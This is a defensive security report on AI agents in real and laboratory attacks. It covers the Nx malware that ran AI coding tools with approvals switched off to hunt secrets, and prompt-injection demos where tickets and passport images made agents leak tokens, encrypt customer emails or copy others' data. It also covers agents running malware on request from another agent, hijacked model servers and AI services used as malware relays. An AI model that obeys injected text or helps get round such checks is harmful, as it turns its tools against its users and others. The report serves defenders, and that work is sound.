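Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the incident, traces the break-in to an automated check on the titles of proposed code changes. A flaw in the check let an outsider run commands with the project's permissions, and the attacker exploited it to steal the token the project used to publish to npm. The team detected the malicious packages because they lacked the signed record that ties a release to the project's build system, but npm lets people install packages without that record.

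Once installed, the malware collected GitHub and npm tokens and other secrets, then published them in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account. It also searched for three command-line AI coding tools, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it tried to run the tool with user approval requests turned off and instructed it to list files that might be worth stealing.

The AI search did not work very well. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* analyses leaked data from more than 1,000 of the 1,700 or more users whose secrets became public. About half had at least one of the three tools, most often Claude. Some attempts failed because of problems such as an account without credit or a login error. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Wiz saw similar refusals from Amazon Q, which uses Claude models. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its runs failed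 because by default it could not read outside its working folder. In many other cases the tool searched only the folder that held Nx and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. The attacker revised the request as new versions went out, but a revision that presented the search as authorised security testing led to more refusals.

The AI search led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in the roughly 20,000 files taken this way. The whole leak contained more than 2,000 such secrets, so the malware's ordinary code must have collected most of them. Gemini's default working-folder limit blocked about the same share of Gemini runs as refusals blocked of Claude runs. Unlike a refusal, the limit does not depend on how the attacker words the request.

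In a second phase, attackers used the stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public, from at least 480 accounts, about two thirds of which belonged to organisations. Wiz found thousands more valid credentials in those repositories. More than 24 hours after GitHub removed the repositories from the first phase, almost 90% of the GitHub tokens leaked in them still worked. The share fell to about 5% only when GitHub revoked tokens in bulk, between the evenings of 29 and 30 August. Many employers could not see the leaks in their own logs because the leaks had appeared in individual developers' accounts. Most of the more than 50 large organisations that Wiz contacted had not known they were affected.

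At least one theft led to a much deeper intrusion, described in Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* and summarised in Help Net Security's *Software vulnerabilities push credential abuse aside in cloud intrusions*. After the Nx compromise, attackers used a stolen GitHub token to enter a company's code repositories. They then exploited the trust between GitHub and the company's cloud provider, which issued temporary credentials to requests from the company's build system. An overly broad cloud role let them create administrator rights, copy data and carry out destructive actions. According to Google Cloud, they had full control of the company's AWS account in under 72 hours.

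It is unclear how much the AI tools contributed to this chain. The Nx attackers did use other people's agents, and their malware had a language model look for interesting files on the developer's machine. But Google Cloud describes the AI assistance as "attempted", and the malware could collect GitHub tokens without a model. There is no public evidence that a secret found by one of the agents, rather than by the malware's ordinary code, gave the attackers access to the next victim.

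### Attacks that use only approved tools

The Nx attacker already had malware running on the developer's machine. An attacker without that access may be able to get a similar result by sending the agent a document. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park calls this *return-to-tool*, an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent use its authorised tools against the people it serves. The name alludes to return-oriented programming, an older technique that builds an attack from pieces of code already in a program.

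TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* demonstrates return-to-tool in three laboratory systems that the company's researchers set up to resemble business applications.

The first was a customer support agent that read tickets from a database and posted replies that customers could see. The same database held login tokens and keys, which the agent's account could read but customers could not. The researchers submitted a ticket with hidden instructions, and the agent read the secrets and posted them as a comment on the ticket, using only two tool calls. The agent's connection to the database was supposed to be read-only, but the connector had a known flaw that let a query escape the restriction. The connector's developers had retired it in July 2025, and the security company Datadog published the flaw a month later. A packaged copy with more than 100,000 downloads stayed on Docker Hub until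 early 2026, when Docker removed it after TrendAI reported the problem.

In the second system, a support agent assigned priorities to new tickets on a schedule, with no human involved. Like other agents that update records, it had permission to write to the database. Instructions in one ticket led it to encrypt every address in the customer email column with the database's own encryption function. It then assigned the ticket a priority as usual. Customers could no longer log in by email or reset their passwords. The researchers needed seven versions of the ticket to get a reliable result, and they reproduced the attack with six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The owner might be able to recover the passphrase from the database's transaction log. Managed cloud databases typically keep this log for several days, but a self-managed database may discard it within minutes or hours.

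The third system processed passports for identity checks, as a bank does when it opens an account. Software converted each uploaded image to text, and an agent copied the name, date of birth and other fields into a database. The agent could read and write every customer's record, although an ordinary user could see only their own. Text hidden in one passport image led the agent to copy other customers' passport details into the attacker's record, which the system then displayed to the attacker for confirmation.

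TrendAI tested 200 variants of the hidden text against 13 models, for 2,600 runs. In the fuller account of this work, most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked some or all of the data for at least one variant. This is a weaker claim than the one in Park's preview, which describes the attack as reproduced across 13 frontier models. TrendAI gives no overall success rate in its text and says the test was meant to show breadth rather than rank the models.

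The passport and token cases show more clearly how an attack on an agent can reach others. In the passport case, the agent exposed other customers' data, and in the token case, it handed over credentials that an attacker could use elsewhere. The encryption case is closer to extortion of the owner, although it also harms customers.

TrendAI also overstates how hard these attacks are to see when it concludes that they violated no policies. The first attack used a software flaw to break a read-only rule, and a patched connector would have stopped that write, although this would not have helped if the agent could post the same tokens in its normal replies. Park's argument that access controls decide which tables an agent can read, but not which rows, is true of the simplest permissions, but PostgreSQL, the database in the first two cases, can restrict rows as well. Although no single query was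 forbidden, a ticket-sorting agent has no reason to read a table of login tokens or rewrite every customer's email address. Alerts about unauthorised access will miss such queries, but someone who compares them with the agent's job may notice them.

### Requests from other agents

If an agent cannot do what an attacker wants, it may be able to ask another agent that can. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that would refuse a request from other sources will accept it from another agent. They built agents in isolated environments using 18 models that were current in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents could run terminal commands and had standing instructions to complete tasks "efficiently and securely".

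The researchers tried to make each model install and run malware in three settings. In the first, the attacker typed the request directly to the agent. In the second, a user asked an ordinary question and the agent looked up the answer in a document store, where one document contained the request as hidden text. In the third, one agent read the poisoned document and passed the request to a second agent, which had terminal access. An attack counted as successful if the malware ran and connected back to the researchers' server.

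| Setting | Models that ran the malware at least once |
|---|---|
| Direct request | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Poisoned document store | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Request from another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

The latest version of the study has a new subtitle and a broader description of the agents' tools, but it reports the same three percentages. Each is the share of models that were vulnerable, and Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if any one of six differently worded requests worked. The most effective wording worked in 85.2% of tests across the three settings, so the attacks did not depend on a lucky choice among the six. In the direct test, five models recognised the request as malicious and carried it out anyway. In the document test, every model that ran the malware also gave the user a correct answer, so the user would have had no reason to suspect anything.

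Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. The evidence is weaker than the 100% suggests, because most of the models had already failed the other tests. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 had resisted the poisoned document, and only Llama 4 had resisted the direct request as well. All three ran the malware when another agent asked, which is striking, but there may be reasons other than inherent trust. Under its standing instructions, the second agent was to expect other agents to call on it to complete specific operations, which gave it a reason to comply. The first agent may also have passed on the command without the suspicious text around it.

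The study shows that these models did not reliably refuse when a hostile document told them to run commands in a terminal. It does not measure how likely a deployed system is to fail. A company's agent may have no terminal, may need a person's approval before it runs a command, or may run in a container that cannot connect to an attacker's server. The models are also more than a year old, and later ones may refuse these particular requests. The researchers did not test agents that belonged to different organisations. They suggest that each exchange between agents could give an attacker a way into another company's systems, which is plausible where companies let their agents call one another. However, the experiment covered only a single step between two agents that the researchers controlled, and did not test whether an attack would continue to a third and fourth agent.

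When one agent passes work to another, the owner is safer assuming that the second agent will do whatever the first one asks. In that case, anyone who can get the first agent to read a document can also use the second agent's tools, even if the second agent never reads anything from outside the company.

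## Checking whether attackers are using your model servers

Some attackers have their own agent program and lack only a language model to direct it. They can use someone else's model server, the software that answers requests to a language model, if it accepts requests from strangers. The server's owner then supplies part of the attack even though nobody has hijacked the owner's agents.

### How an attack runs on a borrowed model

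The attacker does not need to break into the server. According to Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, it is enough to enter the server's address in the settings of an ordinary agent program. The attack then runs as follows:

1. The agent program, running on a machine the attacker controls, sends the model server a request that contains its instructions, a list of its tools and usually the target.
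2. The model replies with the next action, such as scanning a particular website.
3. The program carries out the action itself and adds the result to the conversation.
4. It sends the longer conversation back to the server and asks what to do next.

The model server produces text and never connects to the target. Its owner may notice only a busy machine if the server runs the model on their own hardware, or a larger bill if it is a gateway such as LiteLLM, which passes requests on to a paid AI service.

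These servers keep no memory between requests, so the attacker's program has to resend its instructions, its tool descriptions and the conversation so far each time, all as readable text. An owner who stores request bodies (the contents of requests) can therefore learn from one request what the program is for and often whom it targets. Logs that hold only times, addresses and status codes do not contain this information.

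| Who | What their records can show | What their records leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the model server | Requests from an unfamiliar address, extra load or cost, and the attacker's instructions if the owner stores request bodies | The attacker's connections to the target |
| AI company behind a gateway | The same prompts, under the owner's account | The attacker's own address |
| Downstream victim | Scans and login attempts from the attacker's machine | Any sign of the model server |

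### LLMjacking since 2024

The cloud security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" in May 2024 for the unauthorised use of someone else's model. Sysdig's *LLMjacking* describes a case in which attackers stole cloud credentials from a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and tried them on ten AI services hosted by cloud companies. Sysdig estimated that an attack of this kind could, in the worst case, cost the victim about $46,000 a day.

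By September, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) put the possible cost at more than $100,000 a day. Attackers had also begun trying to switch on models that the account's owner had never enabled, so even an organisation that used no AI could be at risk. Some attackers wanted free use for themselves, while others sold access to people AI companies had banned or to customers in countries under sanctions.

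Real bills have since exceeded both estimates. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on incidents that Mandiant handled this year. In some of these incidents, charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million in total, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). Most of the attackers got in with stolen cloud credentials.

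Many of these thefts supply a resale business. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes Jet Night, a service that offers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. Google believes the service can profit at that price only by using stolen keys. One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges. Jet Night's customers may have used the models for anything, so a bill like this is evidence of theft but not of an attack on a third party.

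Attackers don't need to steal credentials if they find an open server. Ollama, a popular program for running models on your own hardware, has no authentication by default. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) cites a count of roughly 175,000 Ollama servers reachable from the internet, in more than 130 countries. The count doesn't measure how many of these servers attackers have used, and some may be decoys.

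Most of the traffic that reaches an open server is exploratory. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy model servers that the fraud-detection company Vectoral put online in late October 2026. Over the next four weeks, they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, with the first malicious request arriving within five hours. About three quarters of the requests only checked what the server was running or whether it was working, and only about 6% of the addresses sent a request for a model to generate anything. An owner who finds an exposed server should therefore expect to see unfamiliar addresses in its logs, but has to look further to learn whether any of them used the model.

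### Attack tools on other people's models

Three security companies captured attack tools in 2026 as the tools tried to use a model server that did not belong to their operators.

Zenity's decoys caught three operators between March and May, and Zenity Labs dates the examples it describes to 19 and 20 March. One operator sent an Ollama decoy a 140,000-character prompt with the instructions for Strix, an AI agent that searches for security flaws and tests them by attacking. Under these instructions, the agent was to take at least 2,000 steps without asking permission. The target given in the conversation was a live French auction site. Repeated commands to try again suggest that a person was steering the agent. Zenity says its sensors blocked the attempt before it was complete, and there is no evidence that the operator got into the site.

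The other two operators did not name a target. One sent the definitions of 150 tools from HexStrike AI, a package that lets an agent run network scanners, password guessers and other attack software. The other connected OpenAI's coding agent Codex to a LiteLLM decoy, which accepted a placeholder key. This operator replaced Codex's usual instructions with a role designed for reverse-engineering websites and suppressing refusals. Across 18 requests, however, the operator typed only test messages, such as a greeting.

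In the detailed account of this case, the decoy received prompts, and any connection to the French site would have come from the operator's own program. *Proof Over Prediction*, Zenity's summary of its wider decoy network, instead describes Strix as running on the hijacked infrastructure, which could give the impression that an exposed model server would itself attack the site.

Sysdig observed an attack tool being developed using an exposed Ollama server. Starting on 12 June, someone used the server for about eight and a half hours to run a program that broke an attack into stages. The same program ran in three more sessions two days later. Clark reports that the model, in separate stages, identified the software on a target, matched it to known flaws, wrote code to test them, searched stolen files for passwords and chose ways to gain higher privileges. A controlling stage linked these steps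 until the program could run commands on the target. The password search accounted for the most requests, well over a hundred.

Because each request carried the instructions for its stage, Sysdig could see the developer add stages and rewrite others during the day. In one version, the model could only propose an attack, and separate code checked whether the attack had worked. The developer also instructed the model to treat text from a target as data and never as orders, a defence against prompt injection. The program requested at least seven models by name, including three commercial ones that Ollama does not offer. Clark concludes that the developer had switched from a paid service to a free one.

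All the targets were on private networks. They included practice applications the developer had set up and an address range that matches the training labs of HackTheBox, a service for learning to break into systems. Clark says the tool's purpose remains unclear and might be legitimate, although taking the computing power was not. Clark says Sysdig could observe the server but does not call it a honeypot, so it may not have been a decoy like Zenity's.

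The most ambitious of the captured tools reached a Symantec honeypot in the summer of 2026. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) summarises the findings, which Symantec published on 21 October. Its request defined about 74 tools, for tasks that included scanning the internet, exploiting web software, copying databases and controlling a botnet. The instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, and included installing cryptocurrency miners and reinfecting systems that the agent had lost. The agent also looked for more exposed model servers, so it could in principle replace any that an owner shut off.

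Symantec's decoy recorded the instructions but did not run the tools, so the capture is good evidence of what the operators wanted but little evidence of how well the agent would have worked. A model might have refused, lost track of its task or failed against real defences long before the hundred-thousandth step. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, adds that a day later the decoy received a second request, from a different address, to decode a script that would install mining software. The decoy did not run that either.

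The honeypot also logged more than 127,000 requests from outside. This figure covers all traffic over the monitoring period, from tens of thousands of addresses, so it is not a count of this agent's attacks. Most of the requests were scans for model servers, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for exposed configuration files.

None of these captures shows an attack that used a borrowed model and went on to harm a downstream victim. In May, Sysdig had documented the opposite case, in which an attacker's agent reached an internal database but the model directing it ran somewhere out of view. An investigator at the breached organisation could not have told from the intrusion alone whether the attacker was paying for the model, had stolen an account or was using a stranger's server. Borrowed models could therefore have contributed to real harm without anyone recognising it.

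### Stolen keys: the OpenCode Console breach

The owner of a paid model account can lose control of it even without an exposed server. OpenCode makes a widely used coding agent and runs Console, an optional online service that lets a team share access to AI models. A team saves its OpenAI, Anthropic or Google key in Console, which uses the key for the team's members without showing it to them.

An intrusion into an old OpenCode system on the night of 16 October 2026 may have exposed some of these keys. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that the breach affected 1.4% of Console users and that OpenCode emailed them the next morning. The company did not give the number of people or keys. Keys added to OpenCode's desktop or command-line programs stayed on users' own machines and were not part of the breach.

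Several users reported charges they did not recognise, ranging from $168 on one Anthropic key to $1,700, but OpenCode has not confirmed that anyone copied or used a key. The company linked the breach to a large-scale "distillation attack", in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model, but did not explain the connection. Nothing published so far shows that anyone used the keys to attack another organisation.

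The breach shows why an owner needs to revoke an exposed key in the dashboard of the AI company that issued it, then replace it wherever it was in use. Deleting the key from Console does not cancel it, and a spending limit in Console does not restrict a thief who sends requests straight to OpenAI or Anthropic. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) passes on advice from the security company Safeguard to create the replacement before revoking the old key, which avoids an interruption. However, an owner who can see a thief running up charges has good reason to revoke first.

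OpenCode has not said when the intruder first got in, so a review of usage should go back before 16 October where records allow. A separate key for each tool, with its own spending limit, makes this review easier and reduces what a thief can do with any one key.

### The check, in order

Steps 1 to 3 check whether a stranger could use a server, and steps 4 and 5 check whether one has. An owner who finds an open server should block outside access immediately and save its logs before restarting or rebuilding it.

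1. **Find exposed servers.** List every model server and gateway, including test systems and any that staff set up for themselves. Then scan the organisation's own internet addresses for port 11434, which Ollama uses, and port 4000, which LiteLLM uses. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but people often change this setting. LiteLLM listens on every network connection from the start, so on a machine with a public address it is open to the internet unless a firewall blocks it.

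2. **Test whether the server enforces authentication.** From outside the network, ask each server for its list of models, once with no key and once with an invented one. It should refuse both requests. A test with the correct key proves nothing, because LiteLLM accepts any key if the owner has not set a master key. Ollama has no login of its own, so the refusal has to come from a proxy in front of it.

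3. **Look for default keys.** Search configuration files and deployment scripts for placeholder keys copied from documentation or examples. Attackers try these, and Zenity Labs found that owners often leave LiteLLM's in place. A gateway with a placeholder key will pass the test in step 2 and still be open to anyone who has read the manual.

4. **Inspect request bodies.** Look for long lists of unfamiliar tools, the names of scanning or password-guessing software, instructions to work without approval, and outside websites or addresses given as targets. Read every field. The Codex operator's messages to Zenity's decoy were harmless greetings, and the revealing text was in a separate field for instructions.

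5. **Compare use with known clients.** Write down which applications should be using each server, from which addresses, with which keys and for which models. Investigate whatever does not match, including requests for models that the server has never offered.

If the owner has not been storing request bodies, step 4 can cover only traffic from the day recording begins. The stored prompts will contain whatever staff and customers type, which may include passwords, so they need restricted access and a short retention period. In the Cursor case, the attacker got the first credentials from old agent records of this kind.

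A large tool list is a useful warning sign but not reliable on its own. The owner's own coding agents may also send very long prompts with dozens of tools, so a rule based on size would flag them every day. It would also miss much of what Sysdig captured, because most stages of that program gave the model one narrow job, such as finding the passwords in a file, and the controlling stage described in most detail had a single general tool for sending web requests. An owner could find such requests by their content, or by noticing hundreds of similar ones from an address that matches no known client. Clark also publishes the distinctive markers that the program used to confirm a successful break-in, and an owner can search stored requests for them.

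Low usage does not rule out an attack either. One group Google investigated tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victim's alerts, so a few small requests from a new address may be the only warning before a very large bill.

The name a client gives itself is weak evidence because anyone can change it. To confirm that its visitor was using Codex, Zenity ran Codex against its own servers and compared the structure of the requests. A server owner can do the same with approved applications and keep the results as a reference.

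An unfamiliar client may also belong to someone who doesn't know they are using the server without permission. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a decoy model server that somebody found and offered to others as a "free" service. The decoy then received a real coding session, including the user's files and working folders. The address in the owner's log may therefore lead to another of the attacker's victims, so it is safer to combine it with evidence from other systems when deciding who was responsible.

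These five steps can miss a model that the attacker installed. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers ran AI models inside cloud systems they had breached, using the victims' computing power. Such a model might not accept connections from the internet or appear on any list of approved servers. The owner is more likely to find it by looking for graphics processors that nobody ordered, or for model software on machines that shouldn't be running it.

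Authentication also does not make up for missing updates. According to Zenity, attackers tried to exploit a serious LiteLLM flaw within five days of its publication in April 2026. Zenity's decoys also recorded almost 3,000 attempts to exploit another flaw that could make the LiteLLM gateway send an attacker its master key and its keys for outside AI services. An owner who finds signs that such an attempt succeeded has to replace all those keys, because the thief can use them without going through the gateway again.

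If a server was open, the machine it runs on needs checking too. Ollama has functions for creating, deleting and downloading models, and without authentication any caller can use them. Lenhard saw visitors try to read system files through these functions, scan the decoy's internal network and replace the model it served. A replacement model could send harmful tool calls to every agent that relies on the server, so the owner should compare the installed models with the original copies. Akamai found malware on its own decoy that could run commands with Ollama's permissions, and closing the port would not remove it.

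## Recognising AI services that carry attackers' traffic

A public AI service accepts requests from almost anyone by design, unlike an exposed model server, which lets strangers in by mistake. An attacker can therefore use the service without breaking into it or hijacking anyone's agent. The attacker can relay messages through it to and from malware on an infected machine, which harms the machine's owner. The attacker can also induce the service to send requests to someone else's website, which harms that site.

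Malware usually connects to a server that the attacker runs, and a defender who learns the server's address can block it. When an AI service relays the traffic, the infected machine connects only to that service, which many companies allow by default. The service only carries the attacker's orders to conventional malware, whereas the hijacked agents in Rehberger's demonstrations act on their orders.

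### SesameOp: orders stored in an OpenAI account

Microsoft's incident responders found a relay of this kind in July 2025, at an organisation where attackers had kept access for several months. Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) does not name the organisation. It concludes that the attackers wanted long-term access for espionage.

The Assistants API was an interface for building custom assistants on OpenAI's models. It also stored the assistants' descriptions and messages, and SesameOp used only this storage:

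1. The attacker left an encrypted command as a message in an OpenAI account, with an assistant whose description read "Payload".
2. The malware, which carried a key to the account, checked the list of assistants, fetched the message, and deleted both the message and the assistant.
3. It decrypted the command and ran it on the infected machine.
4. It posted the encrypted result as a new message, with an assistant named after the machine and marked "Result".

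When no command was waiting, the description was "SLEEP" and a stored message set how long the malware would pause. The attacker and the infected machine never connected to each other. OpenAI's review found that the account made only limited API calls, so no model processed the messages.

OpenAI disabled the key and the account. This closes the channel for every infected machine that uses the key, but it leaves the malware in place. The attackers had also planted web shells (small programs that run commands on a server) inside the network, and responders had to find those separately. Microsoft reported that OpenAI would retire the Assistants API in August 2026, but an attacker could still leave encrypted text in any other service that stores data for whoever holds a key.

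Before asking a provider to disable a key found in malware, an investigator should consider whose it is. If the key belongs to a victim, that victim needs to replace it and investigate the theft. *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims' OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a malware framework that can fall back on its victims' keys. NIK C2 uses those keys to query a model rather than to relay traffic, but the same precaution applies in both cases.

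### Check Point's relay without an account

*AI in the Middle* (Check Point Research, February 2026) demonstrated a relay that needed neither a key nor an account. The relay used the public web pages of Microsoft Copilot and xAI's Grok, both of which could fetch a website for an anonymous visitor.

The researchers' test program opened Copilot or Grok in a hidden browser window and asked the assistant to summarise a website the researchers had set up. The address in the request included information about the infected machine. The assistant fetched the page, which contained a command, and repeated the command in its answer. The program then ran the command, which in the test only opened the Windows calculator. The infected machine contacted Copilot or Grok, which then contacted the attacker's website, so a firewall rule against that website on the victim's network would have blocked nothing.

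The assistants would not fetch unencrypted pages or bare IP addresses. Some checks also blocked or cleaned up requests that openly carried sensitive data, but encoded data got through. Long unreadable strings in the URLs an assistant fetches are therefore worth investigating, although usually only the AI provider has a record of them.

This was a laboratory demonstration, and Check Point had not seen attackers use the method in active campaigns. Microsoft confirmed the finding and changed how Copilot fetches web pages. Intelligibberish's *Researchers Turn Copilot and Grok Into Secret Malware Command Channels* (2026), published on a small news site a few days after the disclosure, noted that xAI had not commented on Grok. Microsoft's change does not protect Grok or any other assistant that fetches pages for anonymous visitors.

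Revoking a key ended the SesameOp channel, but this would not work against the Check Point relay, which used no key. The AI provider can refuse to fetch the attacker's website, but the attacker can register another. A more lasting remedy is to require a login or restrict what the assistant fetches for anonymous visitors, but this also affects every legitimate user. The owner of the infected machine can block its access to the AI service, provided someone has noticed the infection.

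MITRE's ATLAS entry *AI Service Web Interface* (AML.T0114) suggests looking for automated browsers, suspicious prompts, unusual page fetches and signs of the technique in the AI service's own records, since there may be no key or account to monitor.

### Traffic that looks like a relay

Malware can also disguise its traffic as requests to an AI model. Akamai found a remote-access program that sent its messages to a web address ending in /v1/chat/completions, the path that OpenAI and many compatible services use for chat requests. The server was a function that the attackers ran on Tencent Cloud. Akamai says a model could in theory have been behind it, but judges that the attackers chose the path as camouflage. The program could run commands, steal files and take screenshots. Akamai found it while working for its customers but does not describe a particular victim.

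The malware's traffic was thinly disguised as chat requests. A normal chat request includes a key, a model name and a list of messages, but the malware sent only a single encoded string. Akamai compared it with traffic to 151 such addresses among its customers and found that the genuine requests all resembled the usual format, even though there is no formal standard. A defender who can inspect outgoing requests could spot the difference. One who sees only the destination can still investigate chat requests to domains that don't belong to an approved AI provider. In this case, blocking the address works because the infected machine contacts the attacker's server directly.

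A real connection to an AI provider does not prove relaying either, because some malware uses a model to make decisions. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action. Neely (2026), in *When command and control moves into model APIs*, reports that the public sample has dummy credentials and that Cisco Talos, which analysed it, has not confirmed any deployment. Arghire (2026), in *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining*, reports a simpler case in which Grok picks from a list of predefined actions to help the malware stay on a machine.

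An investigator who finds malware of this sort may not find an attacker sending commands, because the malware takes its commands from the model's answers. The provider has a better chance of interrupting it than it had with SesameOp. The prompts have to make sense to the model, so the provider may be able to recognise them. Neely also points out that refusals and rate limits, as well as account controls, can break the loop.

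### Is this ordinary abuse of a cloud service?

Attackers hid commands in Gmail, Dropbox and Notion long before they used AI services. Check Point Research acknowledges this and describes its finding as service abuse. Microsoft says that SesameOp did not depend on a vulnerability or a misconfiguration. This raises the question of whether the AI matters.

In the SesameOp case, it hardly mattered that the service carrying the traffic was an AI service. The attackers could have left the same encrypted messages in a file-storage account, and OpenAI cut off their access as a storage company would have. They used neither an agent nor a model, so this was not a case of an AI agent serving as attack infrastructure, even though the interface is called the Assistants API.

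The Check Point relay does borrow an agent, since the assistant visits a website on the malware's behalf and reports what it finds. Web translators and other services that fetch pages for anonymous visitors are older parallels. In practice, defenders treat traffic to AI assistants differently because staff at many companies use them all day. Companies are therefore reluctant to block the assistants, and an extra connection is easy to overlook. Existing procedures for abuse of cloud services still apply, but responders who rely on the provider suspending an account will need another step.

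### Requests aimed at someone else's website

The idea of making a robot deliver an attack is at least 25 years old. *Against the System* (Zalewski, 2001), published in the hacker magazine Phrack, describes a test on the robots that search engines use to read the web. Zalewski put up a page of links, each containing text of the kind that exploits a flaw in a web server. Robots from AltaVista, Lycos and many other organisations read the page and later followed the links, sending the attack text to a server he had prepared. Some also connected to ports not meant for web traffic.

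The links targeted hypothetical flaws, so the test harmed nobody. Zalewski also imagined, but did not build, a worm that would publish lists of addresses and let the robots infect them. He expected victims to struggle to find the culprit, because it is hard to trace who wrote a web page and many robots did not record where they had found a link. He also doubted that robot operators could filter out every attack, given the number of known flaws. A site could use its robots.txt file to ask robots to stay away, but it would then disappear from search results, and some robots ignored the file anyway.

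A crawler can also do harm by sending too many individually harmless requests. In January 2025, the security researcher Benjamin Flesch reported that ChatGPT's crawler could be made to flood a website. AI Incident Database's *Report 4541* (2025) reproduces his advisory. One of ChatGPT's internal interfaces accepted a list of links and immediately fetched them all in parallel. It did not limit the length of the list or check whether the links led to the same site, so one request to OpenAI could become thousands of requests to a victim. Qrator's *How ChatGPT accidentally became a DDoS weapon* (2025) quotes an estimate by The Register of 20 to 5,000 or more requests a second, and says the interface reportedly required no login.

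Flesch's published test sent 50 requests to a placeholder address, and no one is reported to have used the flaw against a real site. The flaw was in ordinary software around the model, so an attacker would not have had to deceive the model itself. Flesch tried to alert OpenAI, Microsoft (whose cloud the crawler ran on) and Cloudflare, but received only automated replies and closed reports. CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites* reports that OpenAI disabled the interface after the press took an interest, and that Flesch's test then stopped working. Qrator calls this a stopgap. A fuller repair would combine duplicate links, cap the number of links per request, limit how fast the crawler contacts any one site and require a login.

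The 2026 cases come from live traffic. DataDome's *Double Agents* (2026) describes four attempts against customers' or other real sites recorded by the company, which sells protection against bots:

| Where the request came from | Site | What the request attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's browsing agent | Electronics shop | To insert a script into a product page |
| Meta's crawler | Tourism site | To insert a script through a guestbook form |
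| OpenAI's GPTBot | Financial news site | To make the site's database run a command |
| Comet, an AI browser | Financial services sign-up page | To register fake accounts |

DataDome does not report that any of these succeeded. Its evidence is stronger on where the requests came from than on how attackers caused them. For example, it says only that someone probably asked Perplexity to summarise a malicious link. The script in that request would have displayed a harmless message box, the usual test for such a flaw. DataDome's February account calls it an attempt, but its July summary, *The Agentic Threats & Industry Trends Defining 2026 (So Far)* (2026), says that Perplexity was used to execute the attack.

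The OpenAI case may be closer to Zalewski's test than to the misuse of a browsing agent. GPTBot, the crawler that collects OpenAI's training material, could have found the link on a web page without anyone typing it into ChatGPT. The Comet case is different because Comet runs on its user's own computer. If the attacker installed it, they were using their own tool.

The July summary also reports that attackers recruited exposed OpenClaw agents into a botnet, and that about half of the agents' traffic was scanning for vulnerabilities. The owners of these agents are victims too, but a scan from GPTBot's addresses does not mean that anyone has broken into OpenAI.

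Providers cannot count on their agents to refuse such work. hCaptcha, which sells tests for telling people from bots, gave browser agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Manus abusive tasks, such as resetting another person's password. hCaptcha reported that the agents completed 66 of 71 tasks, sometimes after a retry. The company has a commercial interest in this result, but an academic experiment also suggests that agents often fail to refuse.

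Yang and Hu (2026), in *The Agent in the Middle*, gave three commercial agents access to test applications with 44 known flaws and had a malicious user ask them to carry out attacks. The agents used interfaces designed for them instead of browsing pages. With the standard interface, 40 of the 44 attacks worked, and the researchers attributed none of the failures to a refusal. The success rate ranged from 39% to 95% depending on the interface, but changing the agent moved it by at most 4.5 percentage points. A site with such an interface can therefore prevent more attacks by limiting what the interface can do than by choosing which agents to admit, although some of the tighter designs also stopped legitimate tasks.

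### Who can see the traffic and who can stop it

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a machine infected with relaying malware | Which program connected to the AI service, and when | That machine's access to the service, and the malware itself |
| AI provider carrying a relay | The account and its stored data, or the prompt and the pages fetched | The account, if there is one, or the fetching of particular pages |
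| AI provider sending induced requests | What caused each request, if it keeps that record | The requests, at their source |
| Site that receives induced requests | The request itself, its source address and often the AI service's name | The effect of the request on the site, but not its arrival |

The traffic is encrypted, so the owner of an infected machine rarely sees its contents and can learn more from which program opened the connection. Microsoft provides a search that lists the programs contacting OpenAI's API, with the number of devices and days involved. Browser traffic to ChatGPT from an office computer is normal, but a programming utility that contacts OpenAI every day from a server needs an explanation.

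The search would miss the Check Point relay, which used the Copilot and Grok websites. That relay ran inside WebView2, a Microsoft browser component that many legitimate Windows programs use, so its connections may appear under the component's name. The investigator then has to find out which program started WebView2.

The AI provider has the fullest view of a relay but may not know who is using it. When malware uses an assistant anonymously, the provider's logs contain the address of the infected machine, which belongs to a victim. The website that the assistant fetched is a better lead to the attacker. SesameOp used no such website, and OpenAI had an account and an API key to investigate instead.

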